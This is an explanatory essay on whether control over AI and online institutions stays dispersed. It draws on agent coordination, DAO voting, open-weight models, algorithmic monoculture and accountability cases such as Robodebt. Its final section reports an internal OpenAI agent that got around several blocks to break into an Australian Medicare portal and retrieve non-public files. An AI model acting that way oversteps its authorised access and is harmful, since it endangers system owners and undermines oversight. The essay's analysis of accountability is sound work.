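Nobody appointed a leader, but one agent took over much of the coordination. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work traceable to that agent. The agents also developed shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

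These agents had less reason to compete than those in GovSim, where many groups failed to leave enough fish in the lake, and that may help explain their sacrifices. They mostly had the same goal, to get a passing score on the test, and one agent's success didn't reduce another's chance. Many of them were also copies of the same model. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are approximate, because three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records.

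Other communities of agents have also become hierarchical. Passaro and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network where hundreds of thousands of AI agents have formed communities in which a few members have far more contact with others than the rest do. They also mention Emergence World, where groups of dozens of agents have created and maintained shared institutions. If the results of Passaro and colleagues apply to Moltbook, a fairly small number of well-connected accounts might be able to change its customs.

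These communities lack a central authority only while their owners choose not to intervene. The company behind a social network can delete accounts, and OpenAI could stop any of its agents. But these powers are useful only if someone notices in time what the agents are doing.

### AI as a go-between for people who disagree

AI can also help people reach decisions together. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports trials with 5,734 people.

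In a typical trial, a handful of people each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule used the predicted rankings to choose one statement. The participants then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

In one comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. This advantage is modest, and because the human mediators were ordinary participants, it doesn't show that the system would do better than a professional. Groups often became less divided after the process, and the researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population.

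The participants supplied the opinions and criticism, but the researchers set the rules. They chose the questions and the voting method, and trained the system to look for statements that people would endorse. A group could still endorse a vague statement that settles nothing. The participants also didn't have to live with the result, unlike villagers who agree on a grazing limit for their pasture.

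A related experiment in Kentucky had more at stake. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area proposed ideas for its future and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform. Jigsaw, a Google unit, used AI to sort and summarise the results. This made it easier for local leaders to hear from thousands of people, but residents gained no authority, because the leaders had started the process and still decided what to do with the ideas.

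### Corrections that AI writes and people approve

Community Notes gives users of the social network X more direct power. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. As in Buterin's example, X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A thousand ratings from one political camp may therefore count for less than a few dozen from both camps.

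In July 2025, X began a trial that let outside developers' AI systems write notes too, at first on posts where users had asked for one. This adds variation, but people still control selection because they rate the notes, and AI notes have to pass the same test as human ones.

Li and colleagues, who included Community Notes staff, argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) for having AI write notes and volunteers rate them. AI can answer many more posts than volunteers have time for, and the volunteers' ratings can teach it to write better notes. But the paper warns that an AI writer might learn to be persuasive whether or not it is accurate. A rater without time to check a source may not notice the difference.

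The number of notes could also be a problem. Suppose volunteers can rate 10,000 notes a week and people write 8,000. If AI systems add another 40,000, the volunteers can rate only about a fifth of the notes, so whoever decides which ones they see first gains a lot of influence.

X makes that decision. Thousands of people share the decisions about individual notes, but the company can change the program that scores the notes, restrict AI writers or close the whole system. It publishes the program, so outsiders can check how it works. Because a note needs approval from both sides, an accurate one may never appear if one side dislikes what it says.

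### What small experiments leave out

Han and colleagues review research on societies that mix people and AI. In some encouraging studies, very simple bots had a large effect. A few bots that behave partly at random can help people coordinate, probably because they disrupt arrangements that suit each neighbourhood but not the whole group. A few bots that always cooperate can also sustain cooperation among people who might otherwise give up on it.

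The review also explains why such results are hard to extend to whole societies. One reason is that people and AI systems vary much more than the players in most models do. GovSim used five copies of one AI model, and even a single model can be unpredictable. When Bin Tareaf listed two possible actions in the opposite order, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. If such a detail can change the outcome, a result from one model and one set of instructions reveals little about AI agents in general.

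Another reason is that models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although companies own them and may have them act together. Suppose one company runs 4,000 of the 10,000 shopping agents that negotiate with shops. A single change by that company could alter the behaviour of 40% of the buyers overnight, which a model with 10,000 separate agents would miss. Passaro's committed agents come closer to this situation, but the researchers chose their number and position. In a real market, companies would compete for the best-connected positions.

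Laws and norms also change while people and AI adapt to each other, but in most of these experiments the researchers fixed the rules in advance, including what counted as success, who could talk to whom and when the game would end. The agents fishing the lake could not appeal to a court or move to another lake. In the experiments where agents wrote their own rules, they had a little more freedom, but they still could not change how fast the fish bred or what counted as survival.

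Flint Ashery and colleagues showed that agents can form a convention without a coordinator, and Calvano and colleagues showed that sellers' software can keep prices high without an agreement. These studies are much weaker evidence of how often either would happen in a country with courts, elections and angry customers. Twelve simulated months of fishing also can't show whether an arrangement would last as long as the pasture rules of Törbel.

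Han and colleagues suggest experiments with mixed groups of people and AI agents that vary the share of agents, how much people know about them, and whether the agents coordinate. A group of towns could try something similar with a real shared resource, such as water in a dry summer. Some towns could let AI agents bargain over the water on behalf of households while others kept their usual method, and all could measure how much water was left and which households went short.

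## Does dispersed control stay dispersed?

Community Notes depends on a company that can change the rules or close the system. Founders of decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, have tried to do without one. A DAO keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single owner can alter, and its members vote on changes. DAOs are a useful test of whether control can stay dispersed, because they were set up to avoid a centre and outsiders can count many of the votes.

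### How a few holders win a DAO vote

Members vote with tokens, which they earn by taking part, receive from the founders or buy on an exchange. Each token usually counts as one vote. A proposal might cut the fees of a lending service the DAO runs or spend some of the DAO's funds. In an on-chain vote, the programs count the tokens and carry out the result, so no manager can block it. But on-chain votes cost money, and many DAOs vote on an ordinary website instead. Members then have to trust the people who run the site and those who are supposed to act on the result.

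Suppose a DAO has a million tokens. Three large holders own 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 of them, and 9,100 small members own 100 each. The three own only 9% of the tokens. But if they all vote for a proposal and only 6% of the small members, or 546, vote against it, the proposal passes by 90,000 votes to 54,600. Defeating it would have taken 901 small members.

Turnout in real DAOs is about this low. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measurements so far. Lin William Cong and colleagues found an average turnout of 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations. Tom Barbereau and colleagues found that turnout had fallen to 1% or 2% in the latest votes they studied. Across 342 DAOs, Cong's team also found that voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power.

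That last figure partly reflects the low turnout. If only ten people vote and they own equal amounts, each has 10% of the votes, so all ten count as large voters even if none is rich. A study of 872 DAOs looked instead at insiders, meaning developers, administrators and others with a role in the project. In 7.54% of the DAOs, insiders had on average enough votes to decide alone. Insiders don't control most DAOs outright, but they have far more influence than their numbers would suggest.

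Supporters of token voting argue that large holders have a good reason to vote wisely, because a bad decision lowers the value of their tokens. This is probably true of holders who plan to keep their tokens, but a trader could bet that the price will fall and then vote for something harmful. Anyone with enough money can also buy votes just before they need them. In mid-2024 a large holder known as Humpy built up a stake in Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, and used it to pass a proposal that sent some of Compound's funds to a vault under Humpy's control. Many members called this an attack.

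Other voting rules might help. Under one form of quadratic voting, a member's votes equal the square root of their tokens. The three large holders would then have 200, 173 and 141 votes, while the 546 small voters would have 10 each, or 5,460 in total, and would win easily. But DAO members are usually anonymous. If the large holders split their 90,000 tokens among 900 accounts of 100 tokens each, they would have 9,000 votes and win again. To prevent this, someone has to check that each account belongs to a different person, and that checker becomes a kind of central authority.

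Conviction voting gives a vote more weight the longer a member leaves tokens committed to it, which makes it more expensive to sway a single vote by buying tokens. Balietti and colleagues mention both designs but don't measure whether either disperses power in practice. They say more about ConstitutionDAO, which raised over $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution, lost the auction, and returned the money through its software. The process worked well, but the contributors had only one important decision to make and had already agreed on it by joining.

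AI agents could solve the turnout problem by voting on behalf of members who don't have time. If all the small members in the example used one, they could outvote the large holders ten to one. But if 6,000 of them used the same company's agent, that company's model would cast 600,000 of the million votes. Balietti and colleagues also worry that members would stop paying attention, fail to tell the agent when their views changed, or not notice that an attacker had tricked it.

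### Michels and the iron law of oligarchy

These results fit an argument that the sociologist Robert Michels made in *Political Parties* (1911). He argued that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few people, and called this the iron law of oligarchy. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which campaigned for equality. It had too many members to decide everything at meetings, so it employed full-time officials. The officials learned how to run the party, controlled its newspapers and funds, and became hard to replace. Most members were content to leave the work to them.

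DAO members also seem content to leave decisions to others. Ethereum, the blockchain that most DAOs use, fits Michels's account even better. Ten people wrote 68% of the formal proposals to change it, presumably because few others have the expertise. But the large holders in a DAO often start with their power, because the founders reserve tokens for themselves and their investors. Michels's officials gained theirs gradually, so DAOs only partly test his theory.

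Michels's law also has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. And Michels was writing about power within organisations. If a country has five parties, each run by a small group, voters still have a choice. A society can therefore keep power dispersed among oligarchic organisations, provided there are enough of them and people can move between them.

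### How far open models trail the leaders

Only a few organisations lead in AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By late May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model that scored at least 155. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored about 152.

Epoch AI also measured how many months open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no model of any kind was better. For example, if the best open-weight model on 1 May matched the best model available until 1 January, the lag that day was four months. The lag averaged four months over the whole period, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

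The test was fairly generous to open models. Scores are uncertain, so an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. And the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests the real gap could be almost twice what public tests show. But it notes that researchers who run private tests on open models often rent them from outside hosts, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger.

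Newer estimates of the lag for particular skills are longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture (September 2026) and at six to seven months for hacking (October 2026). These estimates don't show that the overall gap has grown, because they measure different things.

A lag of this size gives people a decent fallback. If every leading American company stopped serving a country, its hospitals and banks could still run an open model about as good as the best model from six months earlier, if they had the hardware. But they would need someone to keep making new open models, and few companies can afford to. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

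Those few companies can also stop releasing their models' weights. Alibaba released the weights of a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through the company's own service. The debate over government restrictions on open weights gets more attention, but open models could also become scarce because their makers need revenue.

### Training a model without a data centre

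People who didn't want to depend on any of these companies could try to train a model together over the internet. Training a model normally takes thousands of chips with very fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange updates. Machines on ordinary connections can train one too if they work alone for longer between exchanges and send much smaller updates.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters in this way. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, and about 17 in an average round. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model did about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did slightly worse on several other tests. This was a real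 achievement over ordinary connections, though Meta had released its model more than two years earlier, in 2023.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Pluralis Research, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in May and June 2026, mostly on cheaper consumer graphics cards. The run got 63% as much training out of its computing power as a comparable data centre would. According to the technical report, it used 330 contributors' machines over 40 days, with only about 60 connected at any one time. An opinion piece, Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), claimed instead that the run used thousands of chips.

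| Model | Where it was trained | Arithmetic operations in training | Multiple of Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Over the internet | 3.1 × 10²² | 1 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Over the internet | About 4.8 × 10²³ | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | By one company | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 190 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | By one company | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | By one company | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 |

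The figure for Covenant-72B comes from a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in training. The last three figures are estimates from Epoch AI, which calls the ones for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Even so, Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation that Grok 4 did. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reported the same thousandfold gap for the largest earlier runs.

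Both runs also needed a gatekeeper. For Covenant-72B, a validator scored the participants' updates and chose up to 20 to include in each round. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rules out nearly every household. At Pluralis, a single service called the Authorizer controlled who could join and assigned each machine a part of the model. It could also expel a machine by refusing to renew its credentials. Of 612 would-be contributors, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full.

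Pluralis's machines together held the entire model, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever possessed all of it. The company had its own machines working on all seven parts of the model, and nobody else worked on the first and last. The claim seems right for the contributors, since each of their machines held only one part. Once the run was full, Pluralis supplied 44 of the roughly 104 machines that held parts of the model.

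The Authorizer had the sensible purpose of keeping out saboteurs and machines too slow to help. DAOs that want fair voting similarly need someone to confirm who their members are. An open system can let its participants work without supervision and still depend on one body to admit them.

Better methods for training over long distances may not favour volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large companies can use these methods to train across several of their own data centres, and some already do. If volunteers did catch up with large companies, governments would find AI harder to regulate, because many proposals for monitoring it assume that frontier training happens in a few large, visible places.

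### Ten lenders and one model

Control can also become concentrated while the number of people making decisions stays the same. Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan apply to all ten lenders in a market, and each lender uses a model that wrongly refuses 10% of such people. Each lender then wrongly refuses 10,000 of them. The number who can't get a loan from any lender depends on whether the ten models make the same mistakes.

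| Of 100,000 people who would repay | Ten independent models | Ten models with some shared faults | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by any given lender | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused by the first three they try | 100 | About 4,020 | 10,000 |
| Refused by all ten | Almost certainly none | About 4,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle column, all ten models misjudge the same 4% of applicants, perhaps people who have recently moved from abroad and have no credit history. Each model also makes separate mistakes about the rest. A rejected applicant can usually get around a separate mistake by going to another lender, but that doesn't help with a shared one. No lender would notice from its own figures that mistakes were shared, because its error rate is the same in all three cases. Shared mistakes are also dangerous when all ten lenders approve the same people who can't repay.

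Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop and could lose all of it to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can make worse hires overall if they all rank job applicants with the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. A good candidate whom one firm underrates has a second chance if the next firm judges independently, but not if it uses the same ranking. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm, so separate, sensible choices could lead to this result.

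Using different suppliers helps less than one might hope, because their models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. So as models improve and make fewer mistakes, they may have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

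Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different companies' models also often give very similar answers to requests with no single right answer. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of them compared it to a river or a weaver. Some of the models in Bin Tareaf's naming games also tended to pick the first name in the list. Likely causes of these similarities include overlapping training data and training one model on another's answers.

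Models do differ in some ways. For example, groups based on different models settled on "his" or "her". Quiz answers also can't show how often real lenders would wrongly refuse the same person. AI didn't create the underlying problem, because American lenders already rely heavily on the same few credit bureaus. But the research is good evidence against assuming that ten suppliers provide ten independent opinions.

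### When everyone gets the same advice

Borrowers may also use AI when choosing a loan. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that centrally designed decision aids can narrow people's choices even if the designers mean well. He begins with nudges, which influence people without removing any of their options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that every choice comes with some framing, so officials can't avoid influencing people.

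Koralus replies that a default should also leave people able to learn and adapt. Default pension plans, for example, tend to invest in index funds. That may suit most people now, but if index funds became a bad choice, people who had never thought about their pensions might be slow to respond. He thinks science and markets deserve special respect because they keep correcting themselves, and he values that ability more than the results they produce at any one time.

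AI could extend nudges from a few forms to almost every decision. A central system relies on a particular picture of the world and of which options are sensible. Users rarely consider the options it leaves out, so they are unlikely to discover when it is wrong about them. If a million households ask one model about mortgages and it never mentions an unusual type that would suit many of them, few will try that type and there will be little evidence of how well it works. Personalized advice can make the omission harder to spot, because households that receive different advice can't easily compare it. People also learn what they value partly by making decisions, so a system that guides those decisions may influence the standards they use to judge it.

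Koralus may be overestimating how well nudges work. A 2022 analysis that he cites found no evidence for their effects after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But a conversation can be much more persuasive than a default on a form. In another study he cites, talking to an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. Koralus takes this as an early sign that AI can change people's minds while leaving them in charge of their own judgement, though it also suggests that a badly designed system could do a lot of damage.

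Koralus's remedy is AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the important questions and lets students reach their own conclusions. It might ask a household choosing a mortgage whether it expects to move within five years, and whether it could still pay if interest rates rose by two points, instead of recommending a fixed rate. The household should reach a decision that no other question worth asking would change, a state he calls erotetic equilibrium. Users would own their assistants, keep their conversations private and choose sets of questions from communities they trust.

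Questions can also manipulate people. Koralus gives the example of a food delivery app that asks hurried customers whether they have seen what's popular nearby, which may lead them to order something they wouldn't choose on reflection. He therefore says the assistant must itself be trying to find the truth, but he offers no way for a user to check whether it is. A million households with the same tutor would also tend to consider the same questions and overlook the same ones.

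To prevent that, Koralus wants a market in assistants and question sets, with parts that users can replace separately. This would disperse control more than a single adviser would, but the assistants would still need capable models, which only a few companies make. A household could own its assistant and choose its own questions but still rent the same model as its neighbours to help it think about the answers.

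## What accountability requires and where it breaks down

Suppose a household takes a mortgage that its AI assistant recommended and soon can't afford the payments. The bank points out that the household chose the loan. The firm that sells the assistant says it rents the model from another company, and that company says it never saw the conversation. All three may be telling the truth, yet none of them has to explain to the household what went wrong.

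### A duty to answer to someone

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These include fines, a minister's resignation or the embarrassment of explaining a failure on television. Someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish an agency but can give parliament a reason to. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is giving out information as it pleases.

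By this definition, transparency is not enough. A city could publish the code of the model that ranks its housing applicants without giving anyone the duty to examine it or the power to demand an answer. Consulting residents beforehand isn't accountability either, since Bovens reserves the word for answering after the fact. A minister who can switch off a system controls it, but she is accountable for leaving it on only if someone can make her explain that decision.

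Responsibility is the hardest concept to separate from accountability, partly because many languages use one word for both. Bovens notes in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (2007) that Dutch has two words, *verantwoordelijkheid* for responsibility and *verantwoording* for giving an account. A person can be responsible for harm and never have to answer for it, while a new chief executive may have to answer for harm that a predecessor caused.

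### When everyone contributed and no one decided

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for it.

When AI takes part in a decision, more people contribute to the outcome. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses a claim. The developer of its model accepted a 5% error rate because it assumed that caseworkers would check every refusal. The agency gave caseworkers two minutes per case because it assumed the model was accurate. The caseworker followed the agency's instructions. Everyone did their job as agreed, but the mistake happened because nobody was responsible for making sure the jobs fitted together.

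Bovens discusses several ways around this. Outsiders can treat the organisation as a single actor, make its head answer for everything, blame all members equally, or work out what each person did. Treating the organisation as a single actor is often the most practical, because outsiders don't have to understand its internal workings. But this requires there to be a single organisation. The household with the bad mortgage is dealing with three organisations, and each can blame the others.

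### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be nobody who qualifies for blame, which is a different problem from having too many candidates, as with many hands. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee what it would do. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that its maker didn't write and couldn't predict. Neither the maker nor the user then has the necessary control, and blaming the machine makes little sense.

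The main reply is that people chose to build and use the machine knowing it was unpredictable. A dog owner can't predict whom the dog will bite but still has to keep it on a lead. Deborah Johnson made a related argument in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices about who will answer for a technology, not on its complexity.

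This reply seems right for accountability. A legislature can require a company to explain what its AI does and pay for any harm, even without proof that anyone foresaw it. The reply works less well for blame. If a company tests a model thoroughly and takes every reasonable precaution, but the model still causes harm, making the company pay may be fair, but it is hard to say what the company did wrong. This gap is much smaller than the one Matthias described, and it already exists for ordinary accidents.

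### Blame for the nearest person

Sometimes blame falls on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the human operator can take the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the system.

A crash in Arizona partly fits her description. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez,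 who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road and might otherwise have braked in time. But the investigators also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing little about the boredom that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The same risk exists wherever a law requires a person to review AI decisions. A caseworker who has to approve 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and will often sign off without enough time to find a mistake.

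### Two governments that knew they had a problem

A single authority should be easier to hold to account, since everyone knows who it is. Two well-documented scandals suggest that this isn't enough.

In 2015 Australia's government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic and no AI in the modern sense. The computer took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone claimed benefits for six months while out of work, then earned A$26,000 in the next six. Averaging gave an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the person had earned nothing, so the computer calculated a debt that didn't exist. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

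When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

Several forums could have stopped the scheme sooner. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, few people knew about them. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

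A royal commission condemned the scheme in July 2023, eight years after it began. In 2024 an official inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate six people the commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025. The same year the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. Taxpayers, including some of the victims, therefore bore most of the financial consequences.

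The agency that ran Robodebt is now called Services Australia. In 2024 its new head told The Canberra Times that one big lesson was to test ideas with the public early (*New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates*). Early testing is sensible, but in Bovens's terms it is participation, and the victims of Robodebt mostly lacked a way to make the agency stop.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a learning algorithm from 2013 to choose which claims its staff would check. According to Amnesty International, not being a Dutch citizen raised a parent's risk score. Officials then treated small errors, such as a missing signature, as fraud and demanded that parents repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

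One of the tax authority's own lawyers advised in 2017 that a group of these parents deserved compensation, and the national ombudsman criticised their treatment the same year. But the country's highest administrative court kept upholding demands for full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parliament and the courts shared the blame with officials. The cabinet resigned the following month. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March and also led the next government.

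In both countries the actor was obvious and the forums existed. The forums failed because officials could ignore a judgement or keep it quiet, and in the Dutch case also because the court agreed with the officials. The victims could not take their claims to another agency either. But central control did help after the truth came out, because investigators knew whom to question and a treasury could pay.

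### Suing an organisation that says it has no centre

Victims of a DAO may not have that advantage. Two American cases show how courts have dealt with organisations whose members denied that anyone was in charge.

The first began with bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. In August 2021 its founders handed control of the software to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, they told members this would put the business out of regulators' reach. The CFTC fined the founders and their company $250,000 and sued the DAO for offering such trades illegally.

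The DAO had no office, so the regulator delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge accepted this. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

The CFTC had counted all token holders as members of the DAO if they voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage voting. Turnout in DAOs is already low, and holders who wanted to avoid liability would do best to leave decisions to others, which would concentrate power further.

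In the other case, an investor named Andrew Samuels sued Lido DAO, which runs a service for Ethereum users, after losing money on its tokens. Lido's defenders said it wasn't a legal entity and so couldn't be sued. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the case continue because Lido could be a general partnership. Under California law, people can form one by running a business together for profit, even if they don't mean to. He also kept three investment firms in the case, because Samuels had plausibly claimed that they helped to run Lido, but dropped a fourth that seemed only to have invested. The ruling came early in the case and didn't find anyone liable.

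Partnership law deals bluntly with the problem of many hands. Each partner can be liable for the whole debt, so the court doesn't have to work out who did what. If a court awarded $1 million against a DAO with 500 anonymous partners and one well-known firm, the winner could demand the full amount from the firm. This may be fair to a large investor with influence, but much less so to a small member who happened to use their own name.

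Most of these organisations are very transparent, but their members are usually anonymous, so the public can see exactly what an account did without knowing whom to question. Someone set up the AI and pays for its computing, so Balietti and colleagues go too far when they say that nobody can trace an AI's decisions to an accountable person or organisation. Finding that person may still be slow and expensive.

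### An AI agent in the Medicare files

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a test case for accountability when everyone knows which company's AI is involved. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent met several blocks and found a way around them. The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

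Many of the dates come from emails and text messages that the government released in November and that Information Age arranged into a timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
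| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government announces its response | 144 |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and it then wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that they had also seen the breach as a technical matter to discuss with technical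 staff. But OpenAI had no clear duty to tell anyone. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that it was up to them whether to report.

Parliament did act as a forum. Kwon flew in from the United States, apologised and took questions. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

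The committee also depended on the company for most of its facts. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, a search no parliamentary committee could do itself. Anthropic said at the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, and the committee's members had little way to check this.

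The government wasn't fully open either. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to fix the flaw, but such an agreement would have let the two organisations decide together when the public found out. The messages became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The government still hadn't published its full review in November, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

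OpenAI faced few formal consequences. In September, Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that by November the government had promised new laws for 2027, but that Albanese didn't directly answer reporters who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it broke no existing law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, says that federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

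Bovens counts public embarrassment as a consequence, and here it seems to have had some effect. Around the end of September, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The Medicare breach had reached a public hearing in 109 days, whereas the royal commission's report on Robodebt came eight years after the scheme began. But the Medicare breach did little harm, and OpenAI reported it voluntarily, so a company that kept quiet might not have had to answer for it.

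### What dispersed control takes away and what it adds

A decentralised arrangement most often lacks an actor who can answer for the overall result. If ten lenders' models all refuse the same good borrower, each lender can explain its own refusal, but nobody has to explain why she can't get a loan anywhere. Similarly, if two shops' software keeps prices high without an agreement, each shop can defend its own prices. Decentralised arrangements also tend to lack a forum with authority over everyone involved, because a court can question only the members it can identify and reach, and the rest may live abroad under pseudonyms. Consequences are weaker for the same reason. In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a global register of AI agents and compulsory insurance, so that at least someone can be found and there is money to pay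 for harm.

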